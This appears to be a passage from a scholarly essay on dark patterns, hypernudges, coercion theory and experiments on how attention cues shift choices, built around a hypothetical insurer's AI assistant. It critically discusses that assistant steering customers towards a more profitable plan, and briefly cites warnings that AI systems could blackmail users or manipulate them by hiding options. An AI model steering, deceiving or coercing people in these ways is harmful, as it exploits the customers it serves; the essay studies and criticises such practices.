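The simplest way to apply this idea is to check what a design is for and who gains from it. *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability* (Zac, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses these two criteria to separate dark patterns from benign nudges. A benign nudge mainly serves people's long-term interests by helping them overcome their biases. A dark pattern mainly complicates or obscures a decision in ways that directly benefit the seller and may not benefit the customer. One of the paper's examples is "false hierarchy", in which the more profitable option gets a bold colour and the less profitable one blends into the page.

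Thaler and Sunstein also require a nudge to benefit the person being nudged, but they rely on an easy opt-out to limit the harm if it doesn't. That safeguard is weaker when the company that profits from the choice also decides how visible the opt-out is.

The two criteria can conflict. An insurer might highlight Plan 1 purely for profit when Plan 1 also suits the customer best, so the purpose is selfish but both sides gain. Zac and colleagues admit that distinguishing dark patterns from better nudges requires qualitative judgement, and that scholars and regulators have therefore classified designs inconsistently.

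### Nudging for profit

In 1999 the legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar coined the term "market manipulation" for the way companies exploit the limits of consumers' thinking. One example is a price of $9.99, which people see as closer to $9 than to $10. Hanson and Kysar argued that competition makes such practices hard to give up, because a firm that doesn't exploit a bias may lose business to one that does. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, calls this "nudging for profit" and argues that digital technology makes it much more powerful.

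A good salesperson has always been able to judge a customer by their watch and manner of speaking, but could not redesign the shop for that person. Mass advertising reached millions of people, but with much the same pitch. Online, a company can reach millions and tailor its pitch to each of them. It records what each customer bought and almost bought, designs the whole interaction, and can reach people through their phones instead of waiting for them to come in. Calo calls this combination "the systemization of the personal".

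Calo describes two lines of research relevant to this view. In persuasion profiling, software learns which kind of appeal works on a given person. It might then describe a toothpaste as "best selling" to someone who follows the crowd, and warn someone who responds to scarcity that supplies may run out. In website "morphing", software tests whether a visitor is impulsive or deliberative, or prefers pictures to text, and changes the layout to match. Calo accepts that morphing could be called good web design, since people may find the page easier to use, but objects that the researchers measured success by the likelihood of a sale.

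A company doesn't need to understand a bias to exploit it. In one of Calo's imagined cases, sales data show that people will pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut. The jeweller can raise its prices without knowing why people will pay more.

Calo conceded that some of this was speculation in 2014. In a published response, Vladeck agreed that digital marketing was powerful but expected some factors to reduce the risks. He also thought regulators might be able to address some of the worst abuses with their existing powers, and that some of the restrictions Calo considered might violate the US Constitution's free-speech protections.

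### The hypernudge

Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both steer drivers without forcing them. The speed hump treats every vehicle alike, so it slows down ambulances too. Google Maps gives each driver a route and, if the driver ignores it, works out a new one from the car's position and live traffic data. Yeung calls this kind of nudge a hypernudge. The software keeps adjusting it to the person's behaviour and to patterns across the whole population, and sends data back to the company that designed it.

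Most drivers are glad to get a new route after a wrong turn, so continual adjustment is not objectionable in itself. Yeung is more worried about the gap in power between companies such as Google and Facebook and their users. One change by Facebook can affect millions of people at once, whereas a speed hump affects one or two vehicles at a time. According to figures Yeung cites, the average Facebook user had about 1,500 posts available each day and looked at only 300. What people saw therefore depended largely on Facebook's ranking algorithm, which the company typically changed two or three times a week.

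Yeung doubts that users' consent to these practices means much, partly because reading every privacy policy one meets would take an estimated 244 hours a year. Agreeing to let a company process data is also different from agreeing to let it deceive you. A cafeteria could put up a sign explaining that it displays healthy food more prominently so that customers will choose it. Yeung thinks this might remove the deception but would probably make the nudge less effective.

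Yeung goes further and likens users' consent to that of a compulsive gambler. The comparison seems too strong for someone using a map to get home, though it may be fair for someone using an app designed to keep people scrolling.

### Digital vulnerability

Under European consumer law, courts usually judge a commercial practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. They make an exception for practices that affect groups who are vulnerable because of age, infirmity or credulity. Helberger, Sax and colleagues (2022), in *Choice Architectures in the Digital Economy*, argue that this exception should be the rule online, because anyone can be vulnerable to a system that observes them and controls the screen, a condition they call digital vulnerability.

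Helberger and colleagues distinguish being open to exploitation from being exploited. A company that holds a persuasion profile of a customer has made that customer vulnerable even if it never uses the profile. The vulnerability comes partly from the design of the service, which lets the company keep testing what works, and partly from the data it collects. It also grows as the company learns more about the customer and the customer comes to trust the company.

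They give the example of Pokémon Go, a phone game in which players walk around the real world to catch virtual creatures. Players can buy "incubators" to hatch eggs. The company can change which creatures hatch, see how that affects incubator sales, and then offer a bulk discount during a limited-time event with the creatures that proved popular. A player who looked only at the discount would see an ordinary special offer.

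Helberger and colleagues think some people are more vulnerable than others. One person may copy friends while another clicks whichever button stands out, and people who understand technology may be harder to mislead. Critics of universal theories of vulnerability still object that such a broad concept can obscure the needs of particular groups.

The evidence gives some support to protecting everyone. Zac and colleagues tested dark patterns on a fictitious trading platform and found that people in all groups were susceptible, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made a material difference. They also cite earlier work that found less educated people more susceptible. Their experiment used common dark patterns such as false hierarchy, so it is stronger evidence that most people can be steered than that a system which studies people makes them more vulnerable.

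### Small cues, repeated

Helberger and colleagues consider it inadequate to assess a button or a clock by itself, as the other accounts can, because a message is only one part of a system that generates and adjusts it. In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) extend the point to features such as autoplay and infinite scrolling, which wear people down over time. They trace the problem to "digital asymmetry", the imbalance of power between companies and consumers combined with a commercial incentive to exploit it.

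A weak cue can change more choices than a strong one if it is repeated often enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer shows a false countdown once to 20,000 customers and changes the choices of 10 percent of them, or 2,000 choices. Its assistant also shows the insurer's preferred option in a slightly warmer colour at every renewal and for every optional extra, two million times a year. The colour changes only 1 percent of choices, but that is 20,000 a year. If the insurer tests shades until the effect reaches 2 percent, the total doubles. Yet someone reviewing a single screen would probably object to the countdown and approve the colour.

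The sum does not account for the chance that people will tune out a cue they see too often, as they do with repeated warnings, although constant testing could help the insurer replace it. More importantly, a large total effect can be good. A hospital's red dose warning might also appear two million times and prevent thousands of errors. Repetition makes the total effect larger, but whether that is a reason to object still depends on whom the cue serves.

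### Sellers always want the sale

Shop windows are designed to sell, so a seller's interest alone can't make a display a dark pattern. Calo therefore proposes that courts and regulators should step in only where the incentives of the company and the consumer clearly diverge. A hospital that searches its records for dangerous drug combinations wants what its patients want, whereas a florist who charges someone more after a fight with their spouse is acting against the customer's interest.

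This limit still covers too much, because buyers always want to pay less and sellers want them to pay more. But Calo's definition of digital market manipulation also requires the company to exploit the gap between how people would act if pursuing their own interests and how they act when pushed. That requirement largely determines what counts as manipulation, and it brings back the problem of deciding which cues distort judgement. Brenncke (2023) points out in *A Theory of Exploitation for Consumer Law* that it remains unclear when an online design exploits biased consumers, even though European lawmakers have started to regulate the practice. Calo argues that drawing such lines is normal legal work, since courts already have to decide when a contract term is unconscionable or an influence undue.

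Calo's comparison with estate agents is more helpful for understanding AI assistants. An agent who helps someone buy a house knows the market and how much the buyer can afford, but often earns a larger commission if the buyer pays more. Some jurisdictions therefore require these agents to deal fairly with buyers. An insurer's AI assistant is in much the same position if customers tell it about their savings and their leaking pipes. A conflict of interest matters less with the greengrocer because customers don't mistake a greengrocer for an adviser.

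Good intentions aren't enough to make steering acceptable either. A charity that earns nothing from sales might run the assistant and use a false countdown to hurry people into buying flood cover they badly need. Its purpose would be good and the customers would benefit, but it would still have lied to them. For this reason, Yeung separates the complaint that a nudge may serve a bad motive from the complaint that even a well-meant nudge may deceive people by exploiting their weaknesses. Conflicting interests are a good reason to examine a cue closely, but a cue can be dishonest without them.

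### Duties on the whole service

It is hard to write a rule for a single screen based on the power of the company behind it. A small broker and a giant platform might both use the same misleading grey button, and it would be strange to forbid it only on the platform. Nearly every website has more control over the page than its visitors do, so the imbalance alone can't separate good designs from bad ones. Helberger and colleagues accept this, and argue that a practice becomes unfair when a seller targets people's vulnerabilities in a way that adversely influences their behaviour.

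They also want the law to avoid the word "manipulation", because they think it implies intent, and a company's intentions should not decide whether its design is fair. This is in tension with a test based on purpose. One way to reconcile them is to look at what the company's software is set to maximise. An insurer that tests different layouts has to pick a measure of success, perhaps total sales or the share of customers whose plan fits their needs. A regulator can check that measure without working out what anyone at the company intended.

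Albert and colleagues would place duties on the service as a whole. They propose banning designs that structurally subject users to a provider's commercial interests at the expense of users' autonomy. They would also make it a breach of professional diligence to exploit digital asymmetry. Companies would have to prove that their designs don't exploit it, because unfair practices may be hidden inside a service, where consumers can't find the evidence.

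In *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025), the European consumer organisation BEUC similarly asks for fairness "by design and by default", and for a definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. The think tank CERRE disagrees in *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026). It sees no need to fundamentally change the average consumer standard, and it would use fairness by design to interpret existing duties instead of creating a new one.

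Duties on the service suit this view better than rules about buttons, but they can be just as vague. A designer told to avoid "hostile" design may not know what to change. These duties are more useful when they lead to something measurable. For instance, a regulator could compare the assistant's recommendations to customers with similar needs before and after the insurer's profit on Plan 1 rises. If the assistant recommends Plan 1 more often after the rise, the insurer should have to explain why.

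### How the four screens fare

Screen D is the worst of the four on this view because the insurer uses its control over documents the customer already depends on to sell another policy. Helberger and colleagues describe a related problem, the "situational monopoly", in which alternatives exist but circumstances leave the customer captive. One example is a car company that presents its own insurance as the only viable choice.

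The false clock on screen C hurries customers for the insurer's benefit, so its purpose makes it unacceptable under this view. It would be even worse if the insurer showed the clock only to people whose past clicks suggested that they panic under time pressure.

The large bright button on screen B is a case of false hierarchy if the insurer chose it because Plan 1 earns more. If Plan 1 is clearly better for this customer, both sides gain and the emphasis is easier to defend. The grey button is no easier to defend, because making a working option look inactive obscures the choice.

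Screen A gives only true reasons, but it could still be unacceptable. The insurer's software might pick the most profitable plan for everyone and then show each customer whichever true facts are most likely to persuade them. If the software instead recommends Plan 2 whenever that plan fits the customer better, even at a lower profit, screen A is acceptable. The customer would see the same page in both cases, so distinguishing them would require records of what the software recommended to many other people.

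## Whether an interface can coerce

Some screens clearly do coerce. Ransomware locks a person's files and then displays a demand for money, and the criminals behind it act much like an armed robber. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that AI systems could also coerce people psychologically by using text and images to blackmail or threaten them. It is less clear whether commercial designs such as a flashing button, a countdown or the locked claims form on screen D are coercive.

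People often call any strong influence coercive, which makes the word less useful. *The shell game*, an article about research ethics, describes a review board that objected to a brochure on clinical trials because it considered the word "hope" coercive. *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive* (Millum and Garnett, 2019) cites a survey of review board members, researchers and others involved in such studies, in which 65 percent of respondents agreed that a payment coerces people if it gets them to join a study they would otherwise have skipped. The same standard would make an advertisement coercive whenever it led someone to buy a product they would not otherwise have bought.

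### Nozick on threats and offers

Most modern work on coercion starts from a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on coercion summarises his definition as six conditions. For an insurer that wants to stop a customer from declining Plan 1, they would be:

1. The insurer aims to keep the customer from declining.
2. It communicates a claim to the customer.
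3. The claim indicates that if the customer declines, the insurer will do something that makes declining less attractive than accepting.
4. The customer finds the claim credible.
5. The customer does not decline.
6. Part of the customer's reason is to make the announced consequence less likely.

This list needs a way to tell threats from offers. A robber proposes to hurt a passer-by who doesn't pay, and a travel agent proposes to withhold a holiday from a customer who doesn't pay. Both attach an unwelcome result to refusing. Nozick distinguishes them by comparing that result with a baseline, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". The robber is making a threat because people who keep their money are not normally hurt, while the travel agent is making an offer because people who don't pay for a holiday normally don't get one.

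In one of Nozick's examples, whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what "normal" means. A slave owner beats a slave every morning for no reason, then promises to skip the next beating if the slave does a certain task. The promise is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires, because nobody should beat the slave at all. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which makes the promise a threat.

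Software can create the same ambiguity. Suppose an insurer makes customers buy something before they can open its claims form, and does this so often that they come to expect it. If the baseline is what usually happens, opening the form in return for a purchase would count as an offer. But a company shouldn't be able to turn a threat into an offer by repeating it, so the baseline has to include what customers are owed.

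### Wertheimer and Wood on having no alternative

Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book *Coercion* is now the standard starting point for the subject, uses a moral baseline. On his account, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave people worse off than they ought to be, which often means violating their rights. Accounts based on what people would prefer have trouble with customers who haven't paid their electricity bill, since those customers would probably like free power. A supplier that says it will cut them off is not making a threat in Wertheimer's sense, because they have no right to power they haven't paid for.

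Wertheimer also requires that the victim have no reasonable choice but to give in, and whether that is so depends on the demand. The threat of a beating might leave someone no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but it would be much harder to say the same about committing a murder.

A lack of alternatives does not by itself make a choice coerced. Wertheimer (2012), in *Coercion and Undue Inducement in Research*, calls the opposite view "attractive but mistaken". A surgeon does not coerce a patient who agrees to surgery because the only alternative is death. The danger comes from the disease, and the surgeon is not threatening to violate anyone's rights.

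Allen Wood, another philosopher, defines coercion by the victim's situation. According to Harrison's 2015 review of the essay collection *Manipulation*, Wood holds that people are coerced when they either don't choose at all or choose something because they have "no acceptable alternative". Manipulation makes the alternatives less attractive without removing them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) adds that coercion leaves people's ability to decide intact, because it relies on them rationally taking the one option left. A design may therefore manipulate people without coercing them.

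Wood's definition of coercion oddly does not require a coercer, so even a falling tree can coerce the person it hits. Marcia Baron objects that this is more naturally called force, and Kiener reports that almost all theorists require a person or group to be responsible. The disagreement matters for automated systems because a software fault could lock the claims form without anyone at the insurer knowing. The customer would be just as stuck, but on the usual view nobody would have coerced them. That would arguably change if the insurer found the fault and kept it because sales had gone up.

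### Three questions to ask about a screen

These accounts suggest a test with three questions:

1. Would refusing make the person worse off than they were entitled to be?
2. Does the person have an acceptable alternative to giving in?
3. Does the pressure explain why they gave in?

If the answers are yes, no and yes, the company is coercing the person through the screen. The question about entitlement combines Nozick's baseline with Wertheimer's moral version, the question about alternatives comes from Wertheimer and Wood, and the question about explanation comes from Nozick's last two conditions. Kiener gives the example of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake but hands over the money out of pity for the robber. Most theorists would say the robber has not coerced this victim.

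Others treat coercion as a technique that can fail. This view is more practical for a regulator who examines a page before any customer has used it, because the regulator can only judge whether the pressure would probably explain people's choices.

A bluff can coerce, as when a robber threatens someone with an empty gun, so the question about entitlement has to cover what the company says it will do as well as what it would really do. The test covers only wrongful coercion. Many theorists would also call some legitimate threats coercive, such as a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot" and, presumably, a tax website's warning of a lawful fine.

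Deciding what people are entitled to is often the hardest step. An insurance contract gives a customer the right to make a claim, but users of a free website may have no contract promising them access. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues that everyone is entitled to a minimum level of basic capabilities, such as bodily health and control over their environment. By that standard, a job site that is the only place where local employers advertise might wrong people by shutting them out, even if it never promised them access.

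### Buttons, clocks and repeated prompts

By this test, a bright or flashing button is not coercive. A customer who ignores it and chooses Plan 2 gets Plan 2 and loses nothing. Colour and motion affect what people notice, but they do not change what happens to people who refuse. The test does not measure how well a cue works, so even a flash that led 99 percent of customers to click would not be coercion, though it might well be manipulation.

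The flashing could be an unusual exception if it gives some people migraines and stops only when they accept the offer, on a page they cannot avoid using. They would then be accepting to escape pain, so the company might be coercing them. But the coercion would come from the pain, and a loud noise would work as well.

A true countdown normally isn't coercive either. If a discount really ends at midnight, a customer who waits pays what they would have paid without the discount. *Coercion: Frankfurt* (2026), a course handout on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, makes a similar point about a merchant who raises prices. The customers are worse off than before, but the merchant is only making them a poorer offer. A company would be making a threat, with or without a countdown, if it said it would cancel cover the customer had already paid for unless they bought an extra.

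The customer loses nothing by ignoring the false clock on screen C. Even if the deadline were real, they would lose only an offer they had no right to keep. They hurry because they believe something untrue, so "deception" describes the clock better than "coercion". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly observes that giving someone a false warning seems different from coercing them, although it arguably violates their autonomy.

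A lie can still be part of coercion. If the insurer falsely says that the customer's existing cover will end in ten minutes unless they upgrade, it is threatening to take away something they are entitled to, and they may not have time to check the claim. Wertheimer describes a related case, "perceived coercion", in which a patient joins a doctor's study out of a mistaken fear of losing care. A vague renewal notice might give a customer a similar mistaken fear. The insurer has made a tacit threat if it worded the notice to create that fear, but nobody has coerced a customer who simply misread a clear notice.

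Repeated prompts are harder to judge. People may be entitled to have a refusal respected, so asking again could make them slightly worse off than they ought to be. But they can usually refuse again, and another click is a small burden. Millum and Garnett give the example of a threat to pour someone's tea down the sink, which doesn't force the person to comply even if it works. Nagging is more plausibly coercive if the prompts come so often that customers can't use a service they have paid for, because the company is then in effect withholding it.

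### Blocked exits and withheld access

Whether a blocked exit coerces someone depends on whether they have an acceptable alternative. If a shopping page has no button for declining an offer, most people can close the page and lose nothing. A subscription with no way to cancel is more serious, because the company keeps taking money after the customer has a right to stop paying. The customer still has an acceptable alternative if a phone call to the bank would end the payments, but may have to accept a cheaper subscription if nothing else will end them.

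The philosopher David Zimmerman describes an employer who offers a barely liveable wage to someone destitute on an island, while preventing anyone from building boats that would let them leave. Zimmerman considers the offer coercive because the employer is blocking a better option. An insurer could do much the same by refusing to release the claims history that a customer needs to get a quote from a competitor. Its renewal offer might look like an ordinary take-it-or-leave-it price, even though the insurer would be preventing the customer from switching.

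Withholding access can meet all three conditions. The customer with the flooding kitchen can't reach the claims form on screen D without buying Plan 1, even though their existing policy entitles them to claim. If there is no other way to claim in time, they have no acceptable alternative. If they then buy Plan 1 to reach the form, the pressure explains the purchase, and the insurer has coerced them.

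The same lock would not coerce a customer who could claim easily by phone. It also would not coerce someone who had already decided to buy Plan 1 and never noticed the lock, although the insurer would still have been wrong to lock the form.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* goes further and suggests that a recommender system could exert coercive power by hiding results from users who rely on it. This stretches the meaning of coercion, because a customer who never learns that Plan 2 exists feels no pressure and does not buy Plan 1 to avoid something worse. Hiding the plan is better treated as possible manipulation, unless the customer knows there are other plans and the insurer has blocked every way to reach them.

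### Pressure in degrees

A yes-or-no test for coercion can seem too simple, because pressure varies in degree. The philosopher Joel Feinberg measured coercion by how unwelcome the threatened result is to the person and how much pressure they feel. On this approach, a notice that barely bothers one customer might coerce another who is ill or frightened. Kimberly Ferzan, a legal scholar, argues that the conditions for coercion stay the same across contexts but are harder to meet in some. A threat might be serious enough to count as wrongful interference but not serious enough to invalidate a person's consent.

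Kiener describes Caloia's argument that a nudge could coerce people without removing any options. Researchers in El Paso put mirrors in shopping carts to make shoppers more aware of their weight while buying food. Caloia argues that the mirrors could shame obese shoppers badly enough to become coercive, though every product was still on the shelf. This is the best case for saying that a visual cue can coerce. But if the shame is equally strong whatever shoppers buy, putting back a cake does not relieve it. Shoppers may also be able to take another cart.

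Dependence is a more serious problem for the test. Joan McGregor, another philosopher, argues that a stronger party can coerce a weaker one that has nowhere else to go if it takes advantage of its influence over whether the weaker party suffers a significant evil. *The Egalitarian Objection to Coercion* (Lovett, 2024) also bases its objection on unequal power. Suppose a storm is due tonight and only one insurer's assistant will still sell cover, at a terrible price. The insurer did not cause the storm, and refusing leaves the homeowner no worse off than before. This is not coercion by the three questions, but the homeowner might understandably say they had no choice.

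Millum and Garnett distinguish two kinds of coercion to deal with such cases. One makes consent invalid and requires a threat to someone's rights. The other, which they call "coercion as subjection", is a loss of freedom that comes in degrees. It happens when someone acts because they have no other way to avoid something they find unacceptable, and another person, pursuing aims they do not share, has helped put them in that position. The homeowner might be subject to the insurer's will in this sense and still have made a valid contract. If so, it would make more sense to limit the price or bring in other insurers than to cancel the cover.

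Feinberg's approach is a problem for designers because it makes coercion depend on fears they may know nothing about, and they can't remove every cue that might put heavy pressure on somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the threat of a pat on the back could coerce someone with a dire fear of being patted. Extremely tempting offers could count as coercion too.

But defenders of a fixed test need to judge alternatives by the circumstances of the people who have to use them. Suppose the insurer says that customers who can't open the claims form may phone instead, and the wait is two hours. That may be acceptable to a healthy customer with a small leak, but probably not to an 85-year-old who is hard of hearing and standing in a flooded kitchen, or to someone too exhausted or distressed to stay on the line. The insurer could therefore be coercing these customers with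 a screen that only annoys others.

An interface is coercive only if the customer stands to lose something by refusing. A bright button doesn't become coercive when the customer is tired, because a tired customer who ignores it loses nothing. A company that shows its brightest buttons only to tired customers may be manipulating or exploiting them, and European law uses the terms "aggressive practice" and "undue influence" for some kinds of pressure that need not involve a threat. An insurer can't know how tired each customer is, but it can let all of them reach the claims form without buying anything.

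## How far colour, contrast and flashing shift choices

A bright or flashing button leaves every option open, but it can change which one people choose. The seriousness of objections to such cues depends partly on the size of that change. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments on snacks, faces and moral questions. They explain fairly well how attention can tip a close choice, but they are weaker evidence of how a coloured button affects choices on an insurance page.

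### How sudden changes attract attention

Psychologists often study attention by asking people to find a target letter among other letters. One letter, picked at random, has an unusual feature, such as appearing suddenly. That letter is no more likely than the others to be the target, so people gain nothing by checking it first. If they still find the target faster when it is the unusual letter, the feature has probably drawn their attention automatically.

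In 1984 the psychologists Steven Yantis and John Jonides suggested that objects that appear suddenly capture attention. In later experiments, letters that differed from the rest only in colour or brightness did not get the same priority. Yantis and Jonides (1990), in *Abrupt visual onsets and selective attention*, tested whether people can resist this capture. They used a cue to direct attention to one position before the letters appeared, and varied how long people saw the cue and how reliable it was. They concluded, according to the review *Abrupt Onsets in Visual Search*, that sudden appearances capture attention unless people have already directed it elsewhere.

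Some psychologists suspected that the task itself gave people a reason to look at anything that changed. Franconeri, Simons and Junge (2004) tried to remove every such reason and found that some dynamic events still captured attention.

A flashing button keeps reappearing, so it should attract more attention than a steady bright one. The effect should be strongest on a customer who has just opened the page and is looking around. A customer already reading about the insurance excess may not look up. But finding a letter a fraction of a second sooner is very different from buying an insurance plan, so how the extra attention affects purchases needs a separate explanation.

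### How looking can change a choice

The best-known explanation is the attentional drift-diffusion model. *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice* (Krajbich, Armel and Rangel, 2010) developed it from older models of quick decisions. The model treats a choice between options A and B as a running score that starts at zero. Evidence moves the score up towards A or down towards B, with a lot of random noise. The person chooses A when the score reaches +1 and B when it reaches −1.

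In the standard drift-diffusion model, the average movement does not depend on where the person is looking. In the attentional version it does:

- While the person looks at A, the score moves towards A at an average rate of d(rA − θrB).
- While the person looks at B, it moves towards B at an average rate of d(rB − θrA).

Here rA and rB are the values of the two options to the person, and d sets the overall speed. The number θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the option the person is not looking at. Looking makes no difference when θ is 1, and the person completely ignores the option they are not looking at when θ is 0.

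Suppose a customer values Plan A at 3 and Plan B at 4, and θ is 0.3. Looking at A moves the score towards A at a rate of 1.8d (3 − 0.3 × 4), and looking at B moves it towards B at 3.1d (4 − 0.3 × 3). If the customer divides their time equally, the average drift is (1.8d − 3.1d) ÷ 2, or −0.65d, which favours B. If they spend 70 percent of the time looking at A, the average drift is (0.7 × 1.8d) − (0.3 × 3.1d), or +0.33d, which favours A even though the customer still values B more. The drift starts to favour A when A gets more than about 63 percent of the time.

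Because of the noise, the drift makes one option more likely but doesn't guarantee it. Krajbich and colleagues estimated d at 0.0002 per millisecond and the standard deviation of the noise at 0.02. If we treat the average drift as constant, the chance of choosing A with these values is roughly 1 ÷ (1 + e^−m), where m is the drift in units of d.

| Share of looking time on A | Average drift | Approximate chance of choosing A |
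|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.65d | 34% |
| 60% | −0.16d | 46% |
| 63% | about 0 | 50% |
| 70% | +0.33d | 58% |
| 80% | +0.82d | 69% |

A cue can therefore win some sales for the worse plan without reaching the tipping point. Cues have much less effect when one plan is clearly better. If the customer valued B at 8 instead of 4, A would need about 92 percent of the looking time to draw level. If the customer valued B above 10, even looking only at A would move the score towards B.

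The value of 0.3 for θ comes from an experiment with 39 students at the California Institute of Technology. After three hours without food, they rated 70 snacks and then made 100 choices between pairs of them while a camera tracked their eyes. They then ate the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected trial. Krajbich and colleagues fitted the model to half the trials and used it to predict the other half. Its predictions matched the choices well, including people's tendency to pick the item they had looked at for longer. When the researchers fitted the model to each student separately, the average θ was 0.52, which means looking had a weaker effect. Using that value would raise the tipping point in the insurance example from 63 to about 73 percent.

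People might also look longer at a snack because they already want it. Krajbich and colleagues tested a model based on this assumption, and it reproduced the link between looking time and choice only by generating far too many glances. They still warned that their data alone could not prove that looking changes choices.

Experiments that control what people see provide better evidence of cause. In *Facilitating animacy perception by manipulating stimuli exposure time*, participants saw two faces, one for longer than the other, and 57 percent of the time they preferred the one shown longer. The extra time made no difference when they had to say which face was rounder. Longer exposure seems to affect preferences but not every kind of judgement, though the experiment could not separate the effect of exposure from that of eye movements.

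### Bright snacks and hurried choices

Milosavljevic, Navalpakkam and colleagues (2011), in *Relative visual saliency differences induce sizable bias in consumer choice*, came closer to testing a highlighted button. Seven hungry people ranked 15 snacks and then made 1,050 choices each. Each screen showed a candidate snack on the left and another on the right, both surrounded by other snacks as in a vending machine. The researchers kept one candidate at full brightness and dimmed everything else to 65 percent. The snacks appeared for 70 to 500 milliseconds, and people then chose by looking towards the one they wanted.

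When people saw the snacks for less than 200 milliseconds, brightness influenced their choices more than their own rankings did. With longer exposures, their preferences mattered more, but brightness still had a measurable effect at 500 milliseconds.

The strength of the preference also mattered. When the two snacks were at least seven places apart in a person's ranking, people who saw them for 300 milliseconds or more chose their favourite over 70 percent of the time, even when the other snack was brighter. When the snacks were closer in the ranking, people chose the brighter but less-liked one at least 40 percent of the time. Brightness can't explain all of that 40 percent, because people choose inconsistently between snacks they like almost equally.

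Five people then did a similar task while keeping a running count, adding one when a cross on the screen turned green and subtracting one when it turned red. The counting made the effect of brightness last longer. Preferences clearly outweighed brightness only when the snacks stayed on the screen for 1.5 seconds, or one second when people answered with a keyboard. Shoppers who are on the phone or minding a child may be similarly distracted.

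Milosavljevic and colleagues defend their small samples by arguing that hundreds of trials measure each person precisely. Such samples can reasonably show that the effect exists, but seven people are too few to show how much it varies in the population. At the longest exposures, the effect was also smaller than that of moving a snack up one place in the ranking. Milosavljevic and colleagues argue that even an effect this small could be profitable where customers like many of the products about equally.

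People often choose a snack in half a second to two seconds, so these conditions are less artificial than they sound. Comparing two insurance plans properly takes minutes, so the results apply best there when a customer glances at the page and clicks, or has read both plans and finds them about equally good.

Hiding one option makes the bias stronger. Eum, Dolbier and Rangel (2023) tracked the eyes of 50 adults as they chose between two foods, with either both or only one visible at a time. The effect of attention on choice was twice as strong when people could see only one food. The NOMIS Foundation's *Peripheral visual information affects choice* compares this to online shops that display one item at a time. On a phone, a customer might have to swipe from Plan 1 to see Plan 2. That layout could increase the insurer's influence more than a brighter button would, even though the customer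 can still reach both plans.

### Interrupting a moral decision

Attention affects more than choices between crisps and chocolate, which makes its influence more concerning. *Biasing moral decisions by exploiting the dynamics of eye gaze* (Pärnamets, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested its effect on moral questions. Participants heard a statement such as "Murder is sometimes justifiable" and saw two answers, "sometimes justifiable" and "never justifiable". A computer secretly picked one answer as the target and tracked the participant's eyes. It prompted them to decide as soon as they had looked at the target for at least 750 milliseconds and the other answer for at least 250. The researchers controlled only when people had to answer, and did not use brightness or movement to draw attention to the target.

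The 20 participants chose the target in 58 percent of these trials, instead of the expected 50. In interviews afterwards, none of them had noticed that the timing depended on their eyes. In a further experiment, 21 people could answer early. When they waited for the prompt, they chose the target 55 percent of the time.

In 2018 the psychologists Ben Newell and Mike Le Pelley challenged this result. Pärnamets and colleagues had left out of their main analysis any trial that timed out because the participant did not look at both answers for long enough within three seconds. Someone who already firmly rejects the target may barely look at it, so their trial is likely to time out. Leaving out those trials removes many in which the participant was going to choose the other answer. When Newell and Le Pelley repeated the experiment and counted every trial, the effect on moral judgements disappeared.

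In the original data, including the time-outs reduced the effect from 58 percent to 54 but did not remove it, according to Falandays, Spevack and colleagues (2021) in *Decision-Making in the Human-Machine Interface*. Falandays and Spivey (2020), in *Biasing Moral Decisions Using Eye Movements*, repeated the experiment with 56 students. They used moral questions that had split similar students roughly evenly, because a small influence is unlikely to overcome a firm opinion. The students chose the target 63 percent of the time without the time-outs and 52 percent with them. This was significantly above chance in a simple test, but not in a stricter analysis that allowed for differences between people and questions.

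Falandays and colleagues simulated the experiment with a version of the drift-diffusion model and showed how misleading it can be to leave out trials that timed out. The simulated person chose the target in 56 percent of all trials when the two answers had equal value, and in 52 percent when one answer was much more attractive. Without the time-outs, these figures rose to 80 and 89 percent, so the effect looked bigger in the condition where it was actually smaller.

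The challenge seems right about the size of the original effect. Interrupting people at the right moment may shift two to four choices in a hundred on evenly balanced moral questions, and almost none on questions where people have firm views.

### Few direct tests of flashing and button colour

Few published experiments seem to isolate the effect of a flashing button, or of a button's colour, on a considered choice. Falandays and colleagues describe one of the nearest equivalents to a flashing test, an experiment by the psychologists Minou Ghaffari and Susann Fiedler. Two possible answers appeared and disappeared on the screen in a pattern copied from an earlier participant's eye movements. On moral questions, people chose the same answer as that participant 53 percent of the time. There was no effect on questions about everyday helping, such as carrying a stranger's shopping. The pattern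 also controlled how long people could read each answer, which a flashing button with a steady label would not do.

People may also learn to ignore movement that looks like advertising. In a 2005 study of web banners, Burke and colleagues found that people remembered animated banners less well than static ones.

Cookie notices offer a more realistic test of button colour. In *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2021), Graßl and colleagues varied the default, the visual prominence of the buttons and the effort needed to refuse. In their first experiment, most people agreed to the cookies whatever the design. A second experiment used the same techniques to favour privacy. The default and the added effort changed people's choices, but the study reported no such effect for visual prominence. This suggests that a bright button may be weaker than a default or an extra step, but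 it does not show that prominence never works, because many people dismiss cookie notices out of habit.

The drift-diffusion model gives a rough estimate of how much flashing shifts choices. If a customer would have looked at each plan for one second, and the flash adds 0.3 seconds to the time spent on Plan A, then Plan A gets 57 percent of the looking time. With the values in the earlier example, its chance of being chosen rises from 34 to 42 percent, which would be a large effect for such a small cue. But the calculation assumes that a glance caused by a flash counts as much as a glance at a plan the customer is considering. It may not, because the customer might look at the flashing edge of the button without thinking about the plan.

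An insurer could test whether flashing shifts choices by randomly showing some customers a flashing button for Plan 1, others a flashing button for Plan 2, and the rest no flashing button. If each plan sold better when its own button flashed, the flashing would be the likely cause. If the button's colour changed at the same time, the insurer couldn't tell which cue had worked.

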